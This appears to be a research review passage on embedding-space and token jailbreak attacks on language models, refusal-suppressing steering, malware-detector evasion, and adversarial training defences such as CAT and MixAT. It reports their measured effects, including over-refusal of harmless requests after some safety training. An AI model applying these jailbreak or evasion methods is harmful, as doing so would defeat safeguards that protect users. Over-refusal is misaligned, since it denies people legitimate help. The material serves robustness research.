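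The attacker still needs a model to optimise on. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which pictures that jailbroke one model failed on others. Whether an attack transfers may depend on whether the attacker wants a jailbreak or a wrong answer. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) covers models that do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written words. Small pixel changes made these models answer wrongly, and some of the altered pictures also worked on other models.

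Only the text interface requires full projection, and that projection can destroy an attack. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a single vector meant to stall a reasoning model. When the researchers replaced it with its nearest tokens, the attack loss rose sharply.

### The containment argument

The relaxation gap cannot be negative, because every string of tokens is also a list of vectors. For inputs of the same length, therefore,

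min *L*(*z*) over all vectors *z* ≤ min *L*(*s*) over all token strings *s*

This appears to offer a safety test: if even the best vectors cannot make a model misbehave, no text of that length can.

There are two problems with using the test. One is that the best vectors nearly always succeed. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the transformers behind most language models are surjective when the input may be any vectors, which means that every possible output vector has a preimage. Each part of such a network adds something to its input:

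*y* = *x* + *f*(norm(*x*))

The function norm rescales *x* to a limited size, so *f* can add only a limited amount, however large *x* becomes. Suppose *x* is a single number, *f* always lies between −5 and 5, and the attacker wants *y* to be 100. At *x* = 94 the sum is at most 99, and at *x* = 106 it is at least 101. The sum changes continuously, so it equals 100 somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to vectors, and applying the argument to each part of the network in turn covers the whole network.

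For almost any token, some input vectors make the model output it next, regardless of its safety training. Containment therefore gives only a trivial upper limit of 100 per cent on what text can do. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem does not directly apply to text prompts or provide a way to find the vectors. The guarantee is also weaker for longer replies, because it no longer holds in general once a model has to read its own output vector before producing the next one.

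An actual search may also fail to find the best vectors. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) suggests that attacks with free vectors could perhaps give an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success, but they do so only if the optimisation is thorough. When the researchers restricted the size of the vectors, they were less confident that nobody could find a stronger attack.

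In Che and colleagues' tests on the original Llama 3 8B, before any unlearning, the best text attack raised accuracy on the biology test to 75 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the best attack on vectors, hidden states or weights. Giving the model that text's vectors directly would also have scored 75 per cent, so the vector searches had failed to find them.

### Known solutions that searches miss

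Failed token searches are also inconclusive. Carlini and colleagues first tried to make Vicuna produce toxic phrases using two methods, GBDA and ARCA (which searches by swapping tokens). The methods succeeded in at most 8 per cent of cases, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak.

To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests that were certain to have a solution. They placed many different token strings in front of a fixed piece of text, recorded what GPT-2 wrote next, and chose one of the rarest outputs as the target, so at least one string was known to produce it. The table shows how often each method found any string that worked, first with the original number of tokens and then with ten times as many.

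| Method | Original number of tokens | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou and colleagues also tested whether PEZ could recover 20-token prompts from their hidden states. It recovered none of them, even though it ran for longer than a brute-force search that recovered them all.

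Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text that makes otherwise well-behaved models misbehave. They had two reasons. Pictures could make the models misbehave, which showed that harmful input vectors existed, and the text searches had missed solutions that were known to exist.

GCG appeared a month later and succeeded on most requests to Vicuna and Llama 2, so the conjecture was right about those models. But GCG found its suffixes by testing real tokens, not by converting successful vectors, so its success does not show that every harmful vector has matching harmful tokens. Meade and colleagues later found models that were extremely hard to jailbreak with optimised tokens, and their failed searches have the same two possible explanations.

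### Robustness within a small radius

A model might resist every change to a token's vector within some radius. This covers replacing the token with another only if the other token's vector lies within that radius, and usually no other token's vector does.

Jia and colleagues measured the distance from a token to its nearest neighbor as typically 1.0 to 1.2 vector lengths. Rounding can return a different token only if the vector moves at least half that distance. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.1 vector lengths therefore covers infinitely many vectors but, for a typical token, no text other than the original prompt.

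A guarantee that extended to a token's nearest neighbour might add only another spelling of the same word, such as "Cat" for "cat". *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) applies such a guarantee to pairs of tokens whose vectors are close enough. It acknowledges that attacks that change how text splits into tokens can move the input beyond the certified radius.

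### Hidden states that no prompt produces

Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing requests. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt exactly produces the hidden states of a steered model.

The theorem builds on Nikolaou and colleagues' proof of injectivity, the property that different prompts produce different hidden states. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Finding one choice of parameters that gives the prompts different states is enough to show that it is not zero everywhere. A model with randomly initialized parameters then has zero probability of giving both prompts the same state.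 Ordinary training steps preserve this property because they cannot map a region that has volume into a set that has none.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts, and found no pair with the same final state. Someone can deliberately create an exception, for instance by giving two tokens the same row in the embedding table. The result also depends on the inputs being tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that several parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same output, so the network is not invertible for arbitrary inputs.

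The theorem of Mishra and colleagues has a simpler argument when the steering vector is drawn at random. Prompts up to a given length produce only finitely many states, so steering with a random vector almost surely gives a state that none of those prompts produce.

In practice, researchers compute the steering vector from the model's hidden states. They take the average state for prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the average for prompts that do not. The vector therefore depends on the same parameters as the states, so adding it to one prompt's state might produce a state that another prompt could reach. Mishra and colleagues rule this out with the method from the injectivity proof.

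Here is an invented model with a single parameter *θ* and three prompts, a, b and c, whose states are *θ*, *θ*² and *θ*³. Let the steering vector be the state of b minus the state of c. Steering prompt a then gives

*θ* + *θ*² − *θ*³

The steered state equals the state of a only if *θ* is 0 or 1, the state of b only if *θ* is 0, 1 or −1, and the state of c only if *θ* is 0, 1 or −½. For any other *θ*, no prompt produces the steered state. For example, if *θ* = 2, the prompts have states 2, 4 and 8, and the steered state is −2.

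If the steering vector were instead the state of b minus the state of a, adding it to the state of a would give the state of b for every *θ*. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires at least two example prompts on each side, and the proof assumes they vary in length and wording. A further theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's state at one position, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

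Free input vectors are not limited to token embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem applies to each layer of the network, so at any given layer some input vectors reproduce a prompt's steered states, even though almost surely no tokens do.

Both the injectivity theorem and the steering theorem treat a model's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision, so some prompts must share a hidden state. With 16-bit numbers, a hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values, and there are more possible prompts than that once prompts are about 1,930 tokens long. "Almost surely" therefore no longer applies literally, though this does not make any particular steered state reachable. Mishra and colleagues note that their theory does not cover quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, but the one quantised model they tested showed the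 same pattern as the others.

### Tests on three small models

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. Mishra and colleagues steered each model to suppress refusals and, separately, to bring out a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each. They then ran SIPIT, the algorithm that identifies a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time.

SIPIT recovered the prompts from the unsteered states. With the steered states, it failed at the first token in every case because no token produced a state close enough to match. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering, and the model responded to it normally. Khashabi and colleagues had similarly found input vectors that performed their task even though they rounded to an unrelated text.

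SIPIT is limited to prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones that began with up to 64 demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. With 32 or more demonstrations, the models often stopped refusing, as they did under steering. But their hidden states moved further from the steered states as demonstrations were added. The hidden states were closest with no demonstrations, but that prompt did not stop the models from refusing.

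### The same behaviour from a different state

An attacker only needs to reproduce the behaviour that follows from a hidden state, not the state itself, and many states lead to the same behaviour. For example, a model that always picks its most probable next token picks the same token for every final hidden state in a given region, so a prompt only has to produce some state in that region.

Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, and the model complies whenever the first is positive. Steering moves the state to (0.7, 2.2), which no prompt produces.

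| Prompt | State | Distance from the steered state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.3, 2.1) | 1.0 | refuses |
| B | (1.2, 4.0) | 1.9 | complies |
| C | (0.5, −1.0) | 3.2 | complies |

The prompt with the nearest state refuses, while the two others comply. The experiment with demonstrations gave the same pattern in real models.

The theorem also applies to steering vectors of any size. Adding a random vector with a length of one billionth gives a state that almost surely no prompt produces exactly, yet the model will behave practically as it did before. The original prompt therefore imitates the steering almost perfectly. So the fact that no prompt produces the exact state does not, by itself, show whether prompts can imitate the steering.

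Attackers who freely changed the embedding vectors of files given to MalConv, a malware detector, nearly always ended at points that no byte produces. Many of their files still escaped detection after they rounded those points to actual bytes.

Some of the paper's wording claims more than its theorem proves. One caption reads "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but the proof concerns exact hidden states. The main recommendation is narrower and sound. Mishra and colleagues argue that evaluators should report vulnerability to steering and vulnerability to prompts separately, because success with steering does not imply that a prompt can do the same. The objections above are consistent with this, since a steered behaviour may or may not have a prompt that produces it.

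Mishra and colleagues tested seven open models with 572 harmful requests each, using a simple prompt attack and a steering attack. They judged compliance by searching the replies for certain phrases. On six models, steering succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time and the prompt attack between 77 and 99.7 per cent. The seventh was a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand changes to its hidden states. The prompt attack never worked on it, but steering succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

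That last result supports reporting the two separately, but it comes from one simple prompt attack, and a stronger one might have succeeded. The count of successes is also crude, since by the same measure Qwen 2.5 0.5B complied with 56 per cent of the requests without any attack.

Mishra and colleagues plan to study whether prompts can come close to steered states without matching them. Knowing this would be more informative than knowing whether prompts can match the states exactly, but it still would not settle what behaviour prompts can cause. Even if every prompt were proven to stay far from a steered state, a prompt could still cause the same behaviour through a different state, as the prompts with 32 or more demonstrations did.

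## Training on embedding-space perturbations as a defence

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it and teach it to respond correctly to the altered inputs. Attacks on the embedding vectors work well for this because they are fast and need no projection. But almost none of the altered vectors match an input that an attacker could submit, so a model trained on them might still fail on real files and texts.

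### Why real examples are expensive

The training objective contains one search inside another:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for a training input, *y* for the correct answer, *S* for the changes an attacker may make, and E for the average over the training data. The inner search looks for the change that raises the model's loss most, and the outer search adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Each adjustment changes the model, so attacks made against the earlier version become outdated and developers have to keep making new ones.

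If *S* contains every change to the vectors up to a fixed length, the inner search takes only a few gradient steps, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which shrinks the change back to the limit whenever a step exceeds it. If *S* contains only changes that produce real symbols, finding each altered input requires a discrete search like GCG's, which runs the model on hundreds of candidates per step. For malware, the search must also keep the program working.

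### Character flips and embedding noise

In an early comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier in four ways and attacked each version with HotFlip, using only character replacements.

| Added during training | Errors on unaltered stories | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
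| HotFlip's character flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The adversarial noise pushes the classifier towards an error. Miyato and colleagues published the original method in 2017. It adds noise to word embeddings without producing real text. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it to characters, though the method may not have adapted perfectly.

Training on embedding noise lowered the attack's success rate by 11 percentage points, and training on real character flips lowered it by 29. Using real text was not enough by itself, since random character changes helped less than the noise. The flips also had an advantage because the classifier trained on the same kind of attack it later faced.

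Making the flips for training took little computation, because the attack computed one gradient and changed a fifth of the characters at once. The test attack used beam search, and Ebrahimi and colleagues think this difference is the main reason it still succeeded so often.

### Three domains and seven datasets

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues compared training on realistic adversarial examples, which satisfy the constraints of the problem space, with training on unrealistic ones. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack in the same domain. The table shows each model's accuracy on realistic attacks.

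| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News stories | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

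For text, the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, misspells them, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". A proofreading program caught 87.4 per cent of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31 per cent of TextFooler's. But anyone can type a misspelling, and Ebrahimi and colleagues counted such changes as real, so the text experiments compare two kinds of real text and do not test embedding noise. The misspellings remained less useful than the synonyms even when training ran for up to 20 passes through the data instead of five.

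A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and the botnet detectors identify its traffic from statistics such as the number of bytes sent. Some of these statistics depend on each other. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. PGD did not enforce these constraints, and none of its examples satisfied them. Training on these impossible examples still gave complete protection against FENCE, an attack that does enforce the constraints.

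The 100 per cent score should be treated with some caution, because the test used only attacks that disguise botnet traffic as normal, and a detector that called all traffic malicious would score the same. Performance on unaltered traffic was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the detection threshold and so would not reveal a shift towards calling all traffic malicious. On Rbot this area was only 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The robustness figures in the paper's text are also slightly lower than those in its table.

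For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which uses a genetic algorithm to alter working programs. The table's unrealistic examples came from PGD. Another unrealistic attack, MoEvA2, respects some of the rules that link a file's features, but training on it slightly lowered accuracy against AIMED, to 75.75 per cent. Making 6,000 unrealistic examples instead of 1,500 did not help.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples that do not help in small numbers will never help, but a fourfold increase in their number is weak evidence for such a general claim. The malware comparison also put PGD at a disadvantage because the detector was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no gradient. The researchers therefore ran PGD on a separate neural network and added the resulting examples to the forest's training data.

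### Direction and size

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks made. They measured direction by the cosine similarity between the realistic and unrealistic changes to the same input. Their measure of size, which they call aggressiveness, is

‖*x̂* − *x*‖ / ‖*x*ₙₙ − *x*‖

where *x̂* is the altered input and *x*ₙₙ is the nearest original input that the model correctly places in the attacker's desired class.

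Suppose a malicious file's features are (0, 0) and those of the nearest harmless file are (4, 0). An unrealistic attack moves the malicious file to (1, 0), and a realistic one moves it to (1.2, 1.6). As fractions of the original distance between the two files, these moves have sizes 0.25 and 0.5, and their cosine similarity is 0.6.

| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic | Size, realistic |
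|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on unrealistic adversarial examples helps when their perturbations have the same direction as those of realistic examples and a similar size. The malware results fit this well, since PGD's perturbations were tiny and in a different direction, and training on them gave almost no protection.

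The other results fit less well. On Neris and Virut, the realistic changes were about four times as large as PGD's, yet training on PGD examples gave full protection. The two text attacks matched more closely in size and about as closely in direction, but training on the misspellings gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than the misspellings, which therefore left parts of the space uncovered. In the botnet data, by contrast, both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

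Another possible reason for the high text similarities is that the researchers measured them in the classifier's last hidden layer, just before the output. Any attack that changes the answer from positive to negative probably has to shift the text's representation there in roughly the same direction.

The paper's malware figures also list a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, whose average size is 0.02. This is impossible for a ratio that is never negative, unless the average covers hundreds of millions of examples. The number may belong to AIMED, whose standard deviation is listed as 0. If so, a few extreme files could account for much of AIMED's average of 42.

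### Training on altered malware files

Malware researchers had already trained detectors on realistic adversarial examples. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applies the min-max objective to binary features and allows only changes that leave the program working.

For a long time, such training took too much computation for detectors that read raw bytes. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues estimated that one pass through their training data would take 31 years with the slowest of their three attacks, at 4,424 seconds per file. They made the attacks faster, stopped them after a few rounds, and ran more than 140 at once on 13 servers, which reduced the time for one pass to between one and ten days.

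They started with a trained MalConv and trained it further on each of three attacks. One attack replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves pieces of code, and the third adds bytes using Kreuk and colleagues' method. Training on each attack reduced its success rate from 26 to 6 per cent for replacing instructions, from 90 to 5 per cent for moving code, and from 84 to 30 per cent for adding bytes.

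As with HotFlip, training on random changes was a weaker defence than training on guided ones. Training on files with randomly moved code lowered the success rate of the code-moving attack from 90 to 78 per cent, whereas training on guided changes in the same experiment lowered it to 13 per cent.

Lucas and colleagues also tried a shortcut called Greedy. It finds the bytes that most affect the detector's output and gives them misleading values, without checking whether the program still runs. The changes are projected onto ordinary bytes, but the resulting file usually doesn't work as a program. Training with Greedy made the detector somewhat more robust to all three attacks, but it also made the detector miss more ordinary malware.

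*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a follow-up paper by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, improves on this with a method called GreedyBlock. It changes bytes in one to five contiguous blocks, which resemble the additions that real attacks make. GreedyBlock computes a gradient for these bytes, moves their vectors, rounds each to the nearest byte, and repeats these steps up to ten times. It alters only one file in each training batch instead of half the files.

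The table compares the most robust detectors from each type of training. The detection rate is for a threshold at which the detector flags 0.1 per cent of harmless files.

| Training | Success of the strongest attack | Unaltered malware detected | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 96% | |
| Working files from all three attacks | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Greedy | 79% | 76% | 2 days |
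| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on broken files thus gave better protection than training on working ones and took about a sixteenth of the time. But the GreedyBlock detector was the best of 375 versions, and Lucas and colleagues chose it by its results on the same 100 malicious files that the table uses. The reported time covers training only that version. GreedyBlock also includes dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's inputs and internal values to zero during training, so the altered files may not account for all of the protection.

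These results fit the explanation based on direction and size. GreedyBlock's files don't have to run, but the changes to them resemble those in a real attack. The PGD examples that failed to protect Dyrmishi and colleagues' detector hardly resembled AIMED's.

### Continuous training for language models

The first successful adversarial training method for language models used real tokens. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model on GCG suffixes. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the suffixes with small changes to the vectors of the harmful request itself. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises the sum of three terms:

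−log *p*(safe reply | altered request) + log *p*(harmful reply | altered request) − log *p*(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The first two terms train the model to refuse the altered request, and the last keeps the model useful. CAPO, a variant of CAT, replaces the last term with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

CAPO takes ten forward and ten backward passes to produce one altered input, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2. Over the full training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO.

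Xhonneux and colleagues let CAT change each token's vector by at most 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of a token vector. Vectors changed this little almost never round to another token, so CAT's training region usually contains no text other than the original request.

CAT nevertheless made all the tested models more robust on average against three attacks that use real text: GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The last two write jailbreaks in ordinary language. With CAPO, none of the three attacks succeeded against the small model Phi-3-Mini. The tests used only 40 requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but without changing the vectors, robustness did not improve, so the rest of the training cannot explain the gain.

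They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported *p*-value implies that this correlation was calculated from about four models.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tested continuous adversarial training (CAT) on six models. The table also shows how often another language model preferred each model's answers to an older reference model's.

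| Model | GCG success, before | GCG success, after CAT | Answers preferred, before | Answers preferred, after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

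Training took between 6 and 17 minutes per model, but the models' answers became much worse, especially Mistral's. Mistral also had the largest fall in GCG's success apart from Vicuna.

### A theory of why it works

Fu and Wang also offer a mathematical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that reads *N* worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker may move the last *M* examples by a distance of up to *ρ*, while training alters the embedding vectors by up to *ε*. They prove that the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

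(1 + *Mρ*²/*N*²) Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ⁴ / (*σ*ₘᵢₙ⁴ + *ε*⁴)

plus a constant. The numbers *σ*ᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. With the matrix held fixed, the bound falls as *ε* grows, so larger changes during training give a better guarantee.

This does not explain what happens when tokens change, because the attacker in the theorem can make arbitrarily small changes to the input. A change of length *ρ* moves the embedding by at most *σ*ₘₐₓ*ρ*, where *σ*ₘₐₓ is the largest singular value. If *ε* is at least *σ*ₘₐₓ*ρ*, the training region covers every vector the attacker can produce. But changing a token moves the embedding far outside the region that CAT uses.

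The bound suggested that an embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of these values. With the penalty, Vicuna's answers were preferred to the reference model's 65.1 per cent of the time, up from 36.7, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6 to 16.4 per cent. But Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the safety terms from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could have preserved usefulness. Changing the penalty's strength made little consistent difference.

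### Hidden states and rewordings

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the hidden states inside the model instead of the input vectors. *MixAT* (2025) compares it with CAT and introduces a combined method, also called MixAT. This starts from a persuasive rewording of a harmful request and then adds a small change to the vectors:

altered input = vectors of the rewording + *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

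CAT searches only the region around the original request, whereas MixAT covers regions around many rewordings. Writing these takes little computation.

The table shows results for Zephyr 7B. PAP and PAIR both attack with ordinary language, and PAP also supplied MixAT's rewordings. In the column for any attack, a request counts as a success if at least one tested attack worked. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

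| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| LAT (KL version) | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Rewordings only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
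| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT protected well against token suffixes but much less well against rewordings, and training on rewordings alone had the opposite weakness. MixAT did well against both. Adding GCG suffixes to its training improved protection slightly but took eight times as much computation.

LAT did poorly on Zephyr. On Llama 3 8B, a published LAT model stopped every GCG attack, but at least one of the tested attacks still succeeded on 40 per cent of requests. After training with another version of LAT, Zephyr scored 22.9 per cent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the training had badly damaged the model.

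*MixAT*'s results for PAIR conflict with those of Xhonneux and colleagues, who also tested Zephyr. They found that PAIR succeeded on 10 per cent of requests after CAT and 40 per cent after R2D2, whereas *MixAT* reports 42.5 and 7.5 per cent respectively. PAIR uses one language model to write and revise attacks on another, so differences in how it was set up may explain the reversal. Neither paper settles whether continuous or discrete training protects better against PAIR.

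### Refusing harmless requests

In the table for Zephyr, the models that resisted GCG best also tended to refuse harmless requests most often. Only two types of training produced models that still answered more than 90 per cent of harmless requests, and GCG succeeded against those models about half the time. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from a general readiness to refuse.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had trained Zephyr to react to the grammar of a request. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite wording could also get it to answer a dangerous request. The training data consisted largely of commands. Standard tests had missed the problem because they left out the chat template, the fixed text that marks a conversation's turns, and without it the model behaved less like a chatbot and refused less.

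Zephyr refused fewer harmless requests after training with MixAT than with CAT, but MixAT still reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 98 to 40 per cent.

### Training beyond the first words

CAT and R2D2 both reward a standard refusal. A model can learn to start its replies with that refusal yet still give harmful help if an attacker gets it past the opening words. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, found this weakness in a model trained with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), a recent method that uses a wider range of harmful prompts. When they forced the model to start with the first words of a compliant answer, it often continued to comply or produced broken text.

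Their method, ASD, uses two copies of one model. The student reads the attacked request and writes a reply. The teacher reads the original request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's reply. If *p* and *q* are the student's and teacher's probabilities, training reduces

Σ_v *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

at each position, where the sum runs over the tokens *v*. This mainly penalises tokens that the student favours and the teacher considers unlikely. The student can therefore learn to turn back in the middle of a harmful answer. To save memory, the actual training groups all but the teacher's most likely tokens together.

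Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that training only on fixed replies can leave the model's behaviour after other openings undetermined. The proof assumes that a model's predictions at different points can vary independently, which is not true of a real network because the predictions share the same parameters. But they also found the same weakness in experiments. On two models, ASD reduced the success of the best attack more than DAT did, with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but it did not eliminate unnecessary refusals.

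### Do direction and size explain the language-model results?

If we measure perturbations by distance, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, CAT should hardly work. It moves each vector by at most a tenth of the average token vector's length, while replacing a token typically moves the vector by at least that average length. The gap is at least tenfold, though smaller than in the malware experiment, where training on PGD examples failed.

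The comparison changes if size is measured by the effect on the loss. A CAT perturbation can point exactly along the gradient, whereas even the best token in a large random table has a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. If the loss is roughly linear, switching to that token therefore changes the loss about as much as moving the vector along the gradient by 0.07 times its length. A move of that size is within the range that Xhonneux and colleagues used.

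In an invented example, a model refuses a request as long as a certain score is above zero, and the score starts at 2. At its steepest, the score falls by 50 per vector length. A CAT change of 0.05 vector lengths lowers it by 2.5, and the best token lowers it by 3.5, so both attacks succeed. Suppose training on these small CAT changes reduces the slope to 20. The CAT change then lowers the score by only 1, and the token, which is a much longer change, lowers it by 1.4, so the model refuses in both cases.

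This hypothesis depends on the slope staying about the same over the whole distance to the new token. GCG also adds tokens after the request instead of replacing existing ones, so the effects would have to match inside the model, where the request and the suffix interact.

The hypothesis could also explain why CAT does worse against rewordings. A suffix leaves the words of the request in place, while a rewording replaces many of them and may move the model's hidden states in a different direction. *MixAT* compares prompts by cosine similarity and reports that rewordings with added vector changes were the least similar to the original request and closer overall to GCG's prompts, which fits MixAT's wider protection. A more direct test would compare the changes that CAT, GCG and rewordings cause in the same model's hidden states, and check whether protection is best where the changes are most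 similar.
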